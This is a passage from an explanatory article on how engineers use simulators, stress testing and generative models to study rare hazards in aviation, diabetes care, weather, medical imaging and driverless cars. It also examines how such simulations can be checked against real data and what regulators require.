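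*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison over about 6 million simulated encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the chance of a near-collision by 20%, from 2.18 to 1.74 in 10,000. On two other sets of encounters, the reductions were 17% and 54%. In a separate comparison, ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts, so it didn't become safer just by warning pilots more often. These results also come from simulation, but the engineers tested the table on more than the simplified model they had used to calculate it.

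Lee and colleagues also searched for the near-collisions that remained. Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, looks for the most likely series of events that ends in failure. It rewards near-collisions, penalises encounters according to how far apart the aircraft stayed, and favours movements to which the encounter model assigns high probability. The search only controls the random numbers in the simulation, so the software being tested can stay a black box.

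Adaptive stress testing found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Ordinary random sampling, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then steered events towards failure, so the 18% isn't a failure rate. Importance sampling can estimate that rate, while adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures that engineers can study.

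In one of the three-aircraft examples, the pairwise messages that coordinate the aircraft contradicted each other, and all three pilots received the same vertical instruction. The developers already knew about this rare fault and were working on it. The researchers also searched from 2,700 starting points for cases in which only one of the two systems failed. They found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. ACAS X was safer overall but sometimes gave its instruction too late when an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast.

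Engineers supplemented simulation with 279 scripted encounters flown with real aircraft during development, and used the results to correct both the simulator and ACAS X. In a later trial, ACAS X flew on ordinary flights across the United States for nine months, which showed that the alerts and the tracking software still needed changes.

Pilots are the hardest part to simulate. In Lee and colleagues' tests, every simulated pilot obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instructions contradicted those of TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. A search that assumes every pilot eventually obeys can't find this kind of accident.

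### Virtual patients with diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts an insulin pump automatically. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause unconsciousness or death, so developers can't safely try a new dosing algorithm on patients to see whether it fails.

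Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator with 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Each patient is a set of numbers for equations that describe how food, insulin and the liver change blood sugar. The dosing algorithm gives insulin, the patient's blood sugar changes, and the algorithm reacts to the new level. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, reports that simulating a full day takes less than two seconds.

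*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator in 2008 in place of animal trials for testing automated insulin delivery. The University of Virginia reported that its researchers won approval for human trials using only simulation results, which cut development from several years to six months.

Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the first version of the simulator poorly described low blood sugar, the main hazard. In real patients, insulin becomes more powerful once blood sugar falls below a certain level. The original equations left this out, so an algorithm that gave slightly too much insulin could look safer than it was.

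To fix this, the researchers used data from 32 patients whose blood sugar doctors had deliberately lowered, under controlled conditions, to 50 milligrams per decilitre, which is well below the healthy range. Doctors had to induce low blood sugar in real people before the researchers could simulate it properly. The researchers fitted the new equations to readings above 60 and used them to predict the lower ones. The predictions were too low, as they expected, because this version of the equations left out the body's defences against low blood sugar. This is a weak test because they would have expected some underestimate even if the equations were somewhat wrong.

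The virtual patients had a similar gap. When the researchers built the first version, they had reliable data on how the numbers vary together, but only for adults without diabetes. They kept that pattern and changed the averages to represent people with diabetes, then changed them again for adolescents and children. If children with diabetes differ from each other in ways that healthy adults don't, the 100 virtual children would not include those differences.

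The FDA's acceptance of the 2008 and 2013 versions covered only single meals. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a virtual patient in these versions responded to the same meal identically at breakfast and dinner, although real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. A 2017 version added this variation. Simulated trials also generally leave out dosing errors, missed doses and other medicines, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so even a perfect model of the body would miss some dangers.

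The simulator still served its original purpose of letting researchers reject bad algorithms quickly, before they tested others in human trials. An algorithm that fails on virtual patients probably needs more work, but passing doesn't prove it is safe.

### Heatwaves and hurricanes

Weather researchers also steer simulations towards rare events. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, studied week-long summer heatwaves over France and the American Midwest. They started 400 runs of a physics-based climate model in early July and used a fast AI model to forecast, at regular intervals, how each run would develop. They copied the runs that seemed likely to produce extreme heat in early August, stopped some of the others, and adjusted the runs' statistical weights to keep the probabilities correct.

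The 400 runs gave accurate frequencies, judged against a reference set of 50,000 ordinary runs, for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were reliable only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years. The method produced examples of once-in-10,000-year heatwaves more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary runs. The gain in the precision of the probability estimates was smaller for France, peaking at about 25 times and falling to 10 for the rarest events.

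The AI model was useful for guiding the physics-based climate model, but not for replacing it. When the researchers used the AI model alone for 50,000 runs, it got the frequency of even once-a-decade heat wrong. It could still identify which runs were getting hotter, while the physics-based model simulated the heatwaves themselves. The experiment didn't test whether the physics-based model produces extreme heat at the right frequency, so a "once in 50,000 years" heatwave might be more or less common in reality.

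In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) tried to simulate a particular disaster rather than estimate how often one happens. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They made small changes to the simulated weather two days before landfall and used a model to calculate how each change would affect the storm. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated Fiona turned west and hit the US coast much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a lower central pressure (919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940).

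This storm is physically plausible but probably very unlikely. The researchers also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none came close to it. They can't say how likely it is, and their model's grid was too coarse to show the hurricane's core. Emergency planners could still use the storm to test an evacuation plan, but an insurer would need a probability to set a price.

### Behaviour missing from the records

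A driving simulator's behaviour model usually comes from the same kind of records that lack the hazards. Li and colleagues give the example of a sudden obstacle. If only three or four drivers freeze in ten recordings, a simulator can generate a million reactions from those recordings, but the generated reactions add no information about how often people freeze.

Importance sampling can't correct this, because the weight *p*/*q* uses the simulator's value of *p*. If drivers freeze 100 times as often as they do in the model, the estimated rate of crashes caused by freezing will be 100 times too low, and running more simulations will reduce the random error but not this bias. If the probability of someone lying in the road is zero in the model, a team could put a person there in every run and have the car hit them every time, and the estimated crash rate would still be zero.

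Engineers can write the behaviour by hand for a hazard that people can describe. They can place a person in the road, vary the clothing and the light, and train on the scenes even if they don't know how often such scenes occur. Katz and colleagues describe a similar use of expert judgement for new types of aircraft that have too few flights to fit a model to. The experts' guesses then determine what the simulated aircraft do and how often they do it.

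Records from systems already in use can gradually replace some of those guesses. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X instructs a pilot to climb or descend, it broadcasts the details, and analysts combine these messages with tracks of the nearby aircraft. They can then compare what pilots did with what the simulated pilots would have done.

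## Can generative AI supply them?

A simulator built from equations and rules can show only what engineers have put into it. A *world model* is a generative model that learns from video how things look and move. Given a scene and a course of action, it produces the sensor data that would follow, so it can depict a flooded street that no engineer has modelled and no test car has filmed. There is much less evidence on whether cars drive better after training on such scenes.

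### How a world model makes sensor data

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and driving software, describes one of these systems in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). The company started from Cosmos, a general video model, and trained it further on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. In each training step, the software blends a compressed video clip with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the clip to the noise:

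noisy clip = (1 − *t*) × clip + *t* × noise

direction = noise − clip

Here *t* runs from 0 for a clean clip to 1 for pure noise. Subtracting *t* × direction from the noisy clip gives back the original. To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts the direction that the network predicts. The same noise could come from many different clips, so a single prediction tends to give a blurry average of them. The software therefore removes the noise in stages, and the finished version of OmniDreams needs only two.

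NVIDIA steers OmniDreams with a text prompt for the weather and lighting, the most recent frames, and a schematic map that shows the lane lines and a box for each vehicle and pedestrian. In closed-loop simulation, the driving software chooses a path, the simulator moves the car and redraws the map from its new position, and OmniDreams turns the map into the next camera images. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, about half a second of video. The driving software can't change the car's path in response to anything new during that time, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

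The simulator normally controls how other road users move, using a recording or a separate traffic model. OmniDreams draws a child and the swing of their arms, but the simulator determines whether the child runs into the road. More realistic images therefore don't supply the behaviour that ordinary simulators lack.

### Hazards from other people's videos

A video model trained only on one company's fleet recordings will struggle to generate things the fleet never encountered, but other people may have filmed them. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which measure distance with laser pulses. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the weather in a recorded drive, or convert an ordinary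 dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

The examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck blocking the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. They show that the model can produce such scenes on request, but the announcement gives no measurements of whether the cars drove better after training or testing on them. It also doesn't compare the generated lidar with real lidar from similar scenes, which would be hard to find for rare events such as an elephant on the road.

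Public video has sampling biases too. People tend to film and share spectacular events, and they usually film tornadoes from a safe distance. A huge video collection might contain thousands of clips of elephants but very few of people in dark clothes lying on an unlit road, since a camera would hardly pick them up and nobody would have a reason to post the clip.

NVIDIA also presents its rarest scenes as examples. When engineers added an unusual object, such as an animal, to the first image, the video often went wrong because the schematic map had no box for it. They trained another version with some of the boxes for moving objects removed at random, so that it learned to keep an object in the video using only its appearance. The animal then moves in a way that is likely under the video model, which may not be how that animal moves in traffic.

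Even with broad pretraining, NVIDIA still had to look for real examples. Its engineers searched their archive for clips of rare weather, construction zones and vulnerable road users, and gave those clips extra weight in the later stages of training.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that four driving systems ranked in the same order in OmniDreams as in NVIDIA's older simulator, which rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D. Three of the four were the same system with one, two or four cameras. The test covered 501 scenes and counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, so it provides little evidence about generated hazards.

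NVIDIA also turned OmniDreams into a driving system. It collided in 4.2% of tests, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with about five times as many parameters. Over 574 scenes, that is roughly 24 collisions against 40. Most of the difference was in collisions at the rear of the car (3.0% against 5.3%). Frontal collisions differed by only about one scene (0.9% against 1.0%). Learning to generate driving video seems to help a network learn to drive. But NVIDIA doesn't report training this system on generated hazards, so the result isn't evidence that such training helps.

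### Real hazards with generated side views

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates much less of the scene. Dashcams record many rare events, but they usually film only the view ahead, and many driving models also take input from side cameras. OpenLongTail keeps the real front view and generates the missing views.

The software first works out from the video how the car moved and how far away each visible point was. It can then calculate where those points would appear to a camera facing another way. The side cameras share part of their view with the front camera. For the rear cameras, the software uses earlier frames, because a parked van that was ahead a moment ago may now be behind. A video model fills in whatever the front camera never recorded. It generates one view at a time, using the neighbouring views so that a wall continues from one image to the next.

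To test whether the results are useful for training, the researchers fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, another NVIDIA driving model, on different mixtures of data. The model takes a front view, a telephoto view and two side views. The telephoto view was a crop of the front image, so the researchers only had to generate the side views. They then ran each version in closed-loop simulation on rare events rebuilt from real recordings. The score in the table is the simulator's overall driving score, where higher is better. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

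| Data added in training | Score | Collision rate | Collisions this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% | 10 in 17 scenes |
| 10,000 ordinary clips | 0.716 | 11.1% | 2 in 18 |
| Ordinary clips and NVIDIA rare events, all views recorded | 0.764 | 0% | 0 in 18 |
| Ordinary clips and NVIDIA rare events, side views generated | 0.748 | 0% | 0 in 18 |
| The same plus Waymo rare events, all views recorded | 0.736 | 5.6% | 1 in 18 |
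| The same plus Waymo rare events, side views generated | 0.748 | 5.6% | 1 in 18 |

The paper reports 53 test events with two runs each, but the table's collision rates of 5.6% and 11.1% can't come from a whole number of collisions out of 53 or 106. A total of 18 scenes fits every row, if one result is missing for the original model. Splitting those 18 into eight scenes with complex intersections, six with uncommon vehicles, two with cyclists and two with work zones also reproduces the average collision rates and, to within rounding, the average scores. The table therefore appears to cover about a third of the events described in the text.

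Ordinary clips alone produced about 85% of the improvement that Liu and colleagues highlight, a rise in the score from 0.534 to 0.748 with partly generated data. The drop from 10 collisions to 2 is too large to be due to chance, even with so few scenes. The ordinary clips may have helped the model get used to the cameras and the driving style in the test, which would improve its driving in any scene.

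The last two collisions disappeared when the rare events were added, but that difference could easily be chance. If each collision had been equally likely with either version of the model, both would have occurred with the version without rare events a quarter of the time. Zero collisions in 18 scenes is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. The scores improved slightly, from 0.716 to 0.748 or 0.764, but they come from the same few scenes.

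The comparison between recorded and generated side views is more encouraging. There were no collisions with either, and the scores were close, so generated views may be good enough when the danger is straight ahead and the real front camera has filmed it. However, they don't accurately reproduce what a side camera would have seen. On new scenes, the typical pixel in a generated side view was off by 22–24% of the full brightness range, judging by the image-quality scores Liu and colleagues report.

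This could matter a lot for hazards that come from the side. Suppose a driver brakes for a cyclist approaching from the left, outside the front camera's view. The generated left view would probably show an empty street, and a model trained on the clip would learn to brake for no visible reason.

Adding the unusual scenes that Xu and colleagues published from Waymo's logs brought back one collision, at a complex intersection. It happened whether the side views were recorded or generated, so generating them probably wasn't the cause. Liu and colleagues attribute the collision to a mismatch in the scenes. NVIDIA's rare events included 671 clips in which cones, closures or faint markings changed the usual path, and 62 in which a person directed traffic. Waymo's included 52 of the first kind and none of the second. Their explanation is sensible, but one collision can't confirm it, and the score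 on uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765 when the Waymo scenes had generated side views.

The researchers also applied OpenLongTail to Nexar, a large collection of dashcam videos from ordinary motorists. This is probably the most valuable use, because those drivers cover far more road than any test fleet. The driving tests didn't include these videos, so the only evidence so far that this works is that the generated views look plausible.

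### Do synthetic scans improve diagnosis?

Medicine has many more studies of this kind. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 of them, covering X-rays, MRI, CT and other diagnostic images. About three-quarters used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, until the fakes are hard to spot.

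Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped a little. In the median study, recall, the share of ill patients a model catches, rose by 5.3%. This is a relative change, so a model that caught 80% of cases would catch about 84%. The AUC rose by 4.0%. For segmentation, where a model outlines a tumour or an organ, the usual measure of overlap with the correct outline rose by only 1.2%, and it fell by 10.2% when researchers trained on synthetic images alone.

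These medians weight small and large studies equally, and some studies contribute several results. The reviewers judged only 38% of the studies to have a low risk of bias. They also found problems with the separation between the generator's training data and the test data. If a generator was trained on the test patients, its images can carry those patients' features into the training set of the model being tested, much as copying patients before splitting the data would.

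The literature on rare diseases is even harder to interpret. *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research* (Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 118 studies but leaves out unsuccessful or unreliable attempts, so it can show what researchers have tried but not how often it works. Most of the studies checked only whether a model trained on the generated samples scored better, and few checked the samples themselves.

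### What one hospital can pass to another

One of the largest gains comes from bone scans, in which doctors inject a weakly radioactive tracer and photograph where it collects. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN on scans from 9,170 patients at a hospital in Vienna. They then used its images to help train a model that had scans from only 181 patients at a hospital in Brescia, Italy.

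The model was meant to detect signs that cancer had spread to the bones. With the Brescia scans alone, its AUC averaged about 0.54 across five test groups, barely better than guessing. Adding 181 synthetic scans produced no statistically clear improvement. With about 9,000 synthetic scans, the average rose by 0.33, to roughly 0.87. Four doctors who tried to tell synthetic scans from real ones were right about half the time.

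Only 11 of the 181 Brescia patients had signs of bone metastases, compared with 1,055 in Vienna. The synthetic scans let the Brescia model learn from those Vienna patients without anyone sending their scans to Italy. Models trained only on synthetic scans did about as well when given enough of them, which suggests that the Brescia scans added very little.

A second task, detecting signs of cardiac amyloidosis (a disease in which protein builds up in the heart), fits the same explanation. Vienna had 142 patients with these signs, and Brescia already had 68. The synthetic scans raised the AUC by only 0.05 on average, but the model also had less room to improve because its AUC was already between 0.90 and 0.98.

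This result is useful for a small hospital, but it doesn't create examples of a disease that no hospital has recorded. It is closer to federated learning. Vienna could also have sent Brescia a finished diagnostic model, but Brescia can mix synthetic scans with its own and train whatever model it likes.

### A generator needs what is scarce

Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, describe the paradox that researchers want a generator because they have too few images, but need many images to train it. Haberl and colleagues mention the same difficulty, and their results depended on a hospital with 9,170 patients.

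Eckardt and colleagues used microscope images of bone marrow from 1,251 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, 51 with a rare subtype called acute promyelocytic leukaemia, and 236 healthy stem cell donors. The synthetic images were fairly convincing, as eight blood specialists correctly identified 63% of the images as real or synthetic. Yet the synthetic donor images contained no megakaryocytes, the large cells that produce platelets. These cells are sparse in healthy marrow, and the generator had apparently not learned to produce them. The researchers suggest that cutting the slides into small patches also made such large cells rarer in the training images.

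Models trained entirely on synthetic images still had AUCs above 0.95 on real patients, so ordinary scores didn't reveal the omission. A model can separate leukaemia from healthy marrow without megakaryocytes. But a model trained on those images to count megakaryocytes would have no examples to learn from.

When synthetic images doubled the training set, accuracy in distinguishing patients with APL, the rare subtype, from donors rose from 94.2% to 97.1%. But in another experiment in the same paper, a model trained only on real images scored 97.2% on the same task. Differences in setup may explain the gap between the two real-only results, but that gap is at least as large as the apparent gain from synthetic images. In distinguishing APL from the more common leukaemia, accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99.0%, and the two real-only results agree on that task.

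Someone who works on decentralised AI told Gopinath and colleagues that when a team generates data from a few real samples, "everything that is synthetic is around" those samples. The dataset grows, but the new points don't reach the boundary between categories, where more data would be most useful. SMOTE has the same limit because it only blends existing examples.

If the ten clips of a person lying in the road all show adults lying flat, a generator trained only on those clips will mostly produce adults lying flat. It might make 10,000 of them with slightly different clothes, but a child curled up beside a bicycle would still be missing, and the size of the dataset would make this harder to notice.

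### Would a search do just as well?

Any information a generator has about how a hazard looks came from its training data or from something engineers built in. If the training data contain real footage of the hazard, a team could search for that footage and train on it directly.

Real footage has some advantages over generated images. A generated image of a police officer directing traffic might have the wrong hand signal or a sleeve that blends into the background, and a model could learn those errors. A recording shows what the officer actually did. Searching real footage also lets the team count the independent examples. If a search of a million videos finds only three people lying in a road, the team knows how few examples it has, while a generator could produce 3,000 with no indication of how little real data they are based on.

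But the team may not have access to the generator's training videos, and those it finds may come from the wrong camera, have missing views, or show the hazard only in daylight. Generation can help with these problems. OpenLongTail takes a real recording and generates only the parts that the driving model needs and the dashcam didn't film. In medicine, a hospital may have real scans but not be allowed to share them. Synthetic scans solve this problem only if the generator doesn't reproduce patients' data. Haberl and colleagues found no exact copies, but they say no method can yet guarantee that nobody could reconstruct a patient's data.

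A fair comparison would train one model on generated images and another on the same number of real images from the generator's own training collection. If the model trained on real images does as well or better, the generator has added convenience but no information about the hazard. The medical studies usually compare against a model that got no extra data, and beating that model can't show whether the generator added information beyond what was in its training images.

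### When does generation add information?

Information theory gives a precise limit. Let *W* be how a hazard really looks and behaves, *D* everything that went into the generator, including its training data and any rules engineers built in, and *S* the synthetic data. Let I(*W*; *D*) be the *mutual information* between *W* and *D*, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since the generator has no contact with the hazard except through *D*:

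I(*W*; *S*) ≤ I(*W*; *D*)

This is the *data processing inequality*. Once *D* is known, *S* adds no information about *W*, so *D* and *S* together carry exactly I(*W*; *D*). *S* alone can't carry more than the two together.

Synthetic data can still be useful despite the inequality, because *D* can contain much more than the team's own recordings. The Vienna scans were new to the Brescia model. Waymo's fleet may never have encountered a tornado, but other people have posted videos of them. In both cases, the generator passes on information from other data.

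Known physics and geometry can also add information. Pomerleau, for example, used geometry to create shifted images that taught the network something its recordings did not contain. One person interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues trusted synthetic depth data more than outdoor measurements, because the real estimates were unreliable and the synthetic scenes were generated perfectly. Another used artificial scenarios to cover rare cases that would be difficult to observe. These methods work for the parts of a hazard that people already understand.

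Generating data from the same few examples adds no information about the hazard, but it can still improve a model, because models don't use all the information in their data. Training a model on rotated scans, for example, teaches it to ignore the patient's angle, which engineers already knew didn't matter. Some of the gains in the medical studies may come from this effect, or just from giving rare cases more weight.

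Reweighting amplifies coincidences in the ten clips, such as wet tarmac, but a world model could make the road dry in some clips and wet in others, so that wetness no longer predicts a person. It could also turn day into night, because it has learned from other videos how headlights light up a road. How accurately it renders a dark coat in those headlights depends on whether those videos include something similar. If none of them shows a person on the ground trying to crawl out of the way, the model has to generate the movement without an example to learn from.

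## How can a simulated hazard be checked against reality?

Engineers build simulators because they have too few recordings of a hazard, but they need those same recordings to check the simulator. A team with ten clips of a person lying in the road can use all ten to build the simulation, which leaves none for testing, or hold back five, which makes the simulation worse and still allows only a small test.

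A simulated hazard can be wrong in its appearance, behaviour, or frequency. For example, a dark coat might reflect too much light from the headlights, a person in the road might never try to crawl away, or the simulator might put someone there a hundred times too often. Realistic images are not evidence that the behaviour or frequency is right.

### Hiding the worst storms from the model

One way to test a generator is to hide the worst known cases from it and see whether it can produce them. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) tested StormGen this way. StormGen is a model that takes the start of a storm and generates the rest as hourly rainfall maps. Their data covered southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. They removed all 96 storm windows (stretches of the rainfall record) that combined the most extreme durations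 and intensities, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

After training, the researchers generated 32 versions of each missing storm. They gave StormGen the storm's opening rainfall and set it to produce an extreme storm, but did not supply the real storm's duration or intensity. For a typical storm, 11 of the 32 versions (34.4%) came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. If the real storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 50 millimetres an hour, a match had to last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 40 to 62.5 millimetres an hour.

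The share of matches didn't fall systematically as the storms became more severe, so StormGen showed no sign of the ceiling that appeared when researchers removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. But StormGen had an easier task because it was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme.

For Harvey, the researchers supplied one hour of rain from around the time of landfall and generated 64 versions. The median version dropped 268 millimetres on two Houston watersheds over the next 24 hours, about 60% more than the 168 millimetres in the reference data. One version in ten exceeded about 460 millimetres. The reference data come from short forecasts by a weather model, not direct measurements, so this test partly compares one model with another.

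StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, and Tsao and colleagues say its output needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate probabilities. The test also can't show how often such storms begin, because the researchers supplied the beginning of each storm.

According to the paper's introduction, StormGen also helped a small collection of storms match 76% of the floods held back for testing, up from 60%. However, the experiment described in the text used altered weather records in place of StormGen's storms, so it isn't evidence about the model.

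A carmaker could test a driving simulator in the same way, but it can only hide hazards that somebody has recorded.

### Restaging fatal crashes

Researchers can also start from a real accident and change one thing. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated what Waymo's software would have done in fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They could use 72 of the 107 crashes. The others lacked records, took place on unsuitable roads, or involved no vehicle that a Waymo could reasonably replace.

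An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any available crash-recorder data, without knowing that the work was for Waymo. The researchers then simulated the crashes with the software replacing one driver at a time. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react. It avoided 32 of those collisions (82%) and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind. This 82% is unrelated to the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports from real driving.

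The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across traffic, and software that follows the rules avoids such crashes almost automatically. The simulations also left out crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

Reacting to someone else's mistake is a harder test, but the result can depend on details that nobody recorded. Scanlon and colleagues used a single reconstruction of each crash and mostly left out the surrounding traffic because they didn't know where it had been. Their simulated sensors always performed as real ones do on average. They made one cautious assumption, that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash. They acknowledge that the software avoided some collisions by small margins, so slightly different positions or speeds could have changed the outcome.

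The researchers ran each simulation five times, and the outcomes barely varied. The software therefore behaves consistently, but the reconstructions could still be wrong.

Nobody can check these results directly, because no Waymo was in the original crash, but a team can check whether the simulator reproduces that crash with the original drivers. The software in *TRACE* (2026) rebuilds crashes from written reports and applies three criteria. The simulated crash must happen within 5 metres of the reported location, the cars must go straight or turn as reported, and the point of impact on each car must be within two clock positions of the reported one, where 12 is the front and 6 is the rear.

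These criteria are fairly loose. A tolerance of two clock positions either way accepts five of the 12, and none of the criteria covers how hard anyone braked. A reconstruction could get the last second wrong and still pass, even though that second may determine whether another car could have stopped.

Crash records can also reveal unrealistic behaviour in generated scenes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, from October 2026, compares real crashes with the output of several generators. It reports that vehicles in real crashes slow down more and more sharply as the collision approaches, while those from two of the generators mostly kept accelerating. A new generator, CrashSim, reproduced the braking. A car trained only against the accelerating vehicles might learn to escape drivers who are trying to hit it, which is not the usual danger on the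 road.

### Would an attentive person have done as well?

Waymo's first study compared its software with drivers who had crashed, some of them drunk. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. They used the 16 simulations from the first study in which the software had to brake or swerve urgently. The software avoided a collision in 12 of them, and the model driver did so in 10.

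A difference of two in 16 could easily be chance, though the software also had a lower estimated risk of serious injury in every case. It reduced that risk by 93% overall, compared with 84% for the model driver, so much of the benefit in these emergencies came from paying attention. The model driver also approached each emergency exactly as the Waymo did, so the comparison does not measure any advantage from driving carefully beforehand.

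Using the same scene for both drivers makes the comparison less sensitive to errors in the reconstruction. But simulated sensors that perform better than real ones would favour only the software.

Seventy-two crashes from one city can't cover every danger, and Waymo uses a much larger set of tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of which involve a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. To look for gaps, Waymo reviewed cases in which a test driver took control and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. This review can reveal a missing scenario only if something similar happened during road testing.

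Waymo's later driving record supports the conclusion that its cars avoid many crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Very few such crashes are fatal, so this figure doesn't confirm the simulated results for fatal crashes.

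### Using real drives to correct a simulator

For common events, a team can collect a real result and a simulated result for the same situation. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such pairs at NVIDIA with a statistical method called *control variates* to estimate real-world performance more precisely.

Suppose a team wants to know how close its car comes to the nearest vehicle, on average. In 100 real drives, the average is 10 metres. The team repeats the same drives in a simulator and gets 9 metres. It then simulates 1,000 other recorded scenes and gets 8 metres. According to the simulator, the 100 real drives were a little easier than usual, so the team lowers its estimate:

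corrected average = real average + β × (average of extra simulations − average of paired simulations)

10 + 0.9 × (8 − 9) = 9.1 metres

The multiplier β, here 0.9, depends mainly on how closely the real and simulated results rise and fall together. The simulator doesn't have to be right on average. If it always placed other vehicles a metre too close, both simulated averages would be a metre too low, and the difference between them wouldn't change.

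With *n* real drives, *k* extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between the paired results, the best choice of β gives:

corrected variance = (1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)) × original variance

If the correlation in the example is 0.9, the 100 real drives give about the same precision as 380 would without the simulator. NVIDIA's gain was larger. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, Luo and colleagues combined 138 real episodes with 781 extra simulations, which cut the variance by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real episodes for the same precision.

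The method barely helped with a four-legged robot. The correlation between its real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%. Training a small model to translate simulated results into real ones raised the reduction to about 6%. The method gives an uninformative simulator almost no weight, so such a simulator does little harm.

The method can't determine the rate of a hazard that never occurs in the real drives. If none of the 100 real drives ended in a crash, the real results are all zero and can't correlate with the simulated ones. The estimated β is then zero, and so is the corrected crash rate, even if the simulator produced hundreds of crashes.

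Good agreement between simulated and real results on common events can also make a team overconfident about rare ones. Suppose a simulator assumes that a car on ice brakes at 2 metres per second squared when the true figure is 1. At 50 km/h, it predicts a braking distance of 48 metres instead of 96. If all the paired tests took place on dry roads, the correlation could be perfect and nobody would notice the error. The first version of the diabetes simulator had a similar flaw at low blood sugar.

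Luo and colleagues point out that their method estimates averages, not the worst outcomes. It also assumes that the real and simulated situations are random samples from the conditions the system will face. But developers often collect interesting or dangerous situations on purpose.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators accept some simulated tests if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which remains in force as amended, sets out how to do this for fully automated vehicles. Under the original text, manufacturers must document their data and assumptions, identify the inputs that most affect the results, and compare the simulator with real measurements such as speeds and braking times. How closely assessors examine a simulator depends on how much its results influence the automated system and how badly an error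 could hurt someone. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computer models for medical devices takes a similar approach.

The manufacturer proposes how closely the simulator has to match reality and must justify that choice. The regulation also requires that the scenarios used for checking be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way in other scenarios. Nobody can demonstrate this for a hazard without real measurements.

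Manufacturers must also separate random variation from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and add safety margins where necessary. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that existing methods don't provide a general confidence score for simulation results. It recommends checking uncertainty ranges against physical measurements. If a simulator gives 95% ranges for braking distance, about 95 of 100 measured distances should fall inside them. A team can check this on a wet test track, but a type of crash that has happened only twice provides too few measurements.

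Independent spot checks make it harder for a manufacturer to present only its best comparisons. Euro NCAP (2025) lets carmakers use simulation to predict some of their safety results, then picks test conditions at random and repeats them with a real car. If 5% of the predictions were wrong and Euro NCAP repeated ten, it would have a 60% chance of missing all the wrong ones. If half were wrong, the chance would be about 0.1%. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a simulator that is often wrong, but not one that fails in a few unusual conditions. Neither track tests nor mixed-reality trials, which put a real car among virtual vehicles, can show how real people behave.

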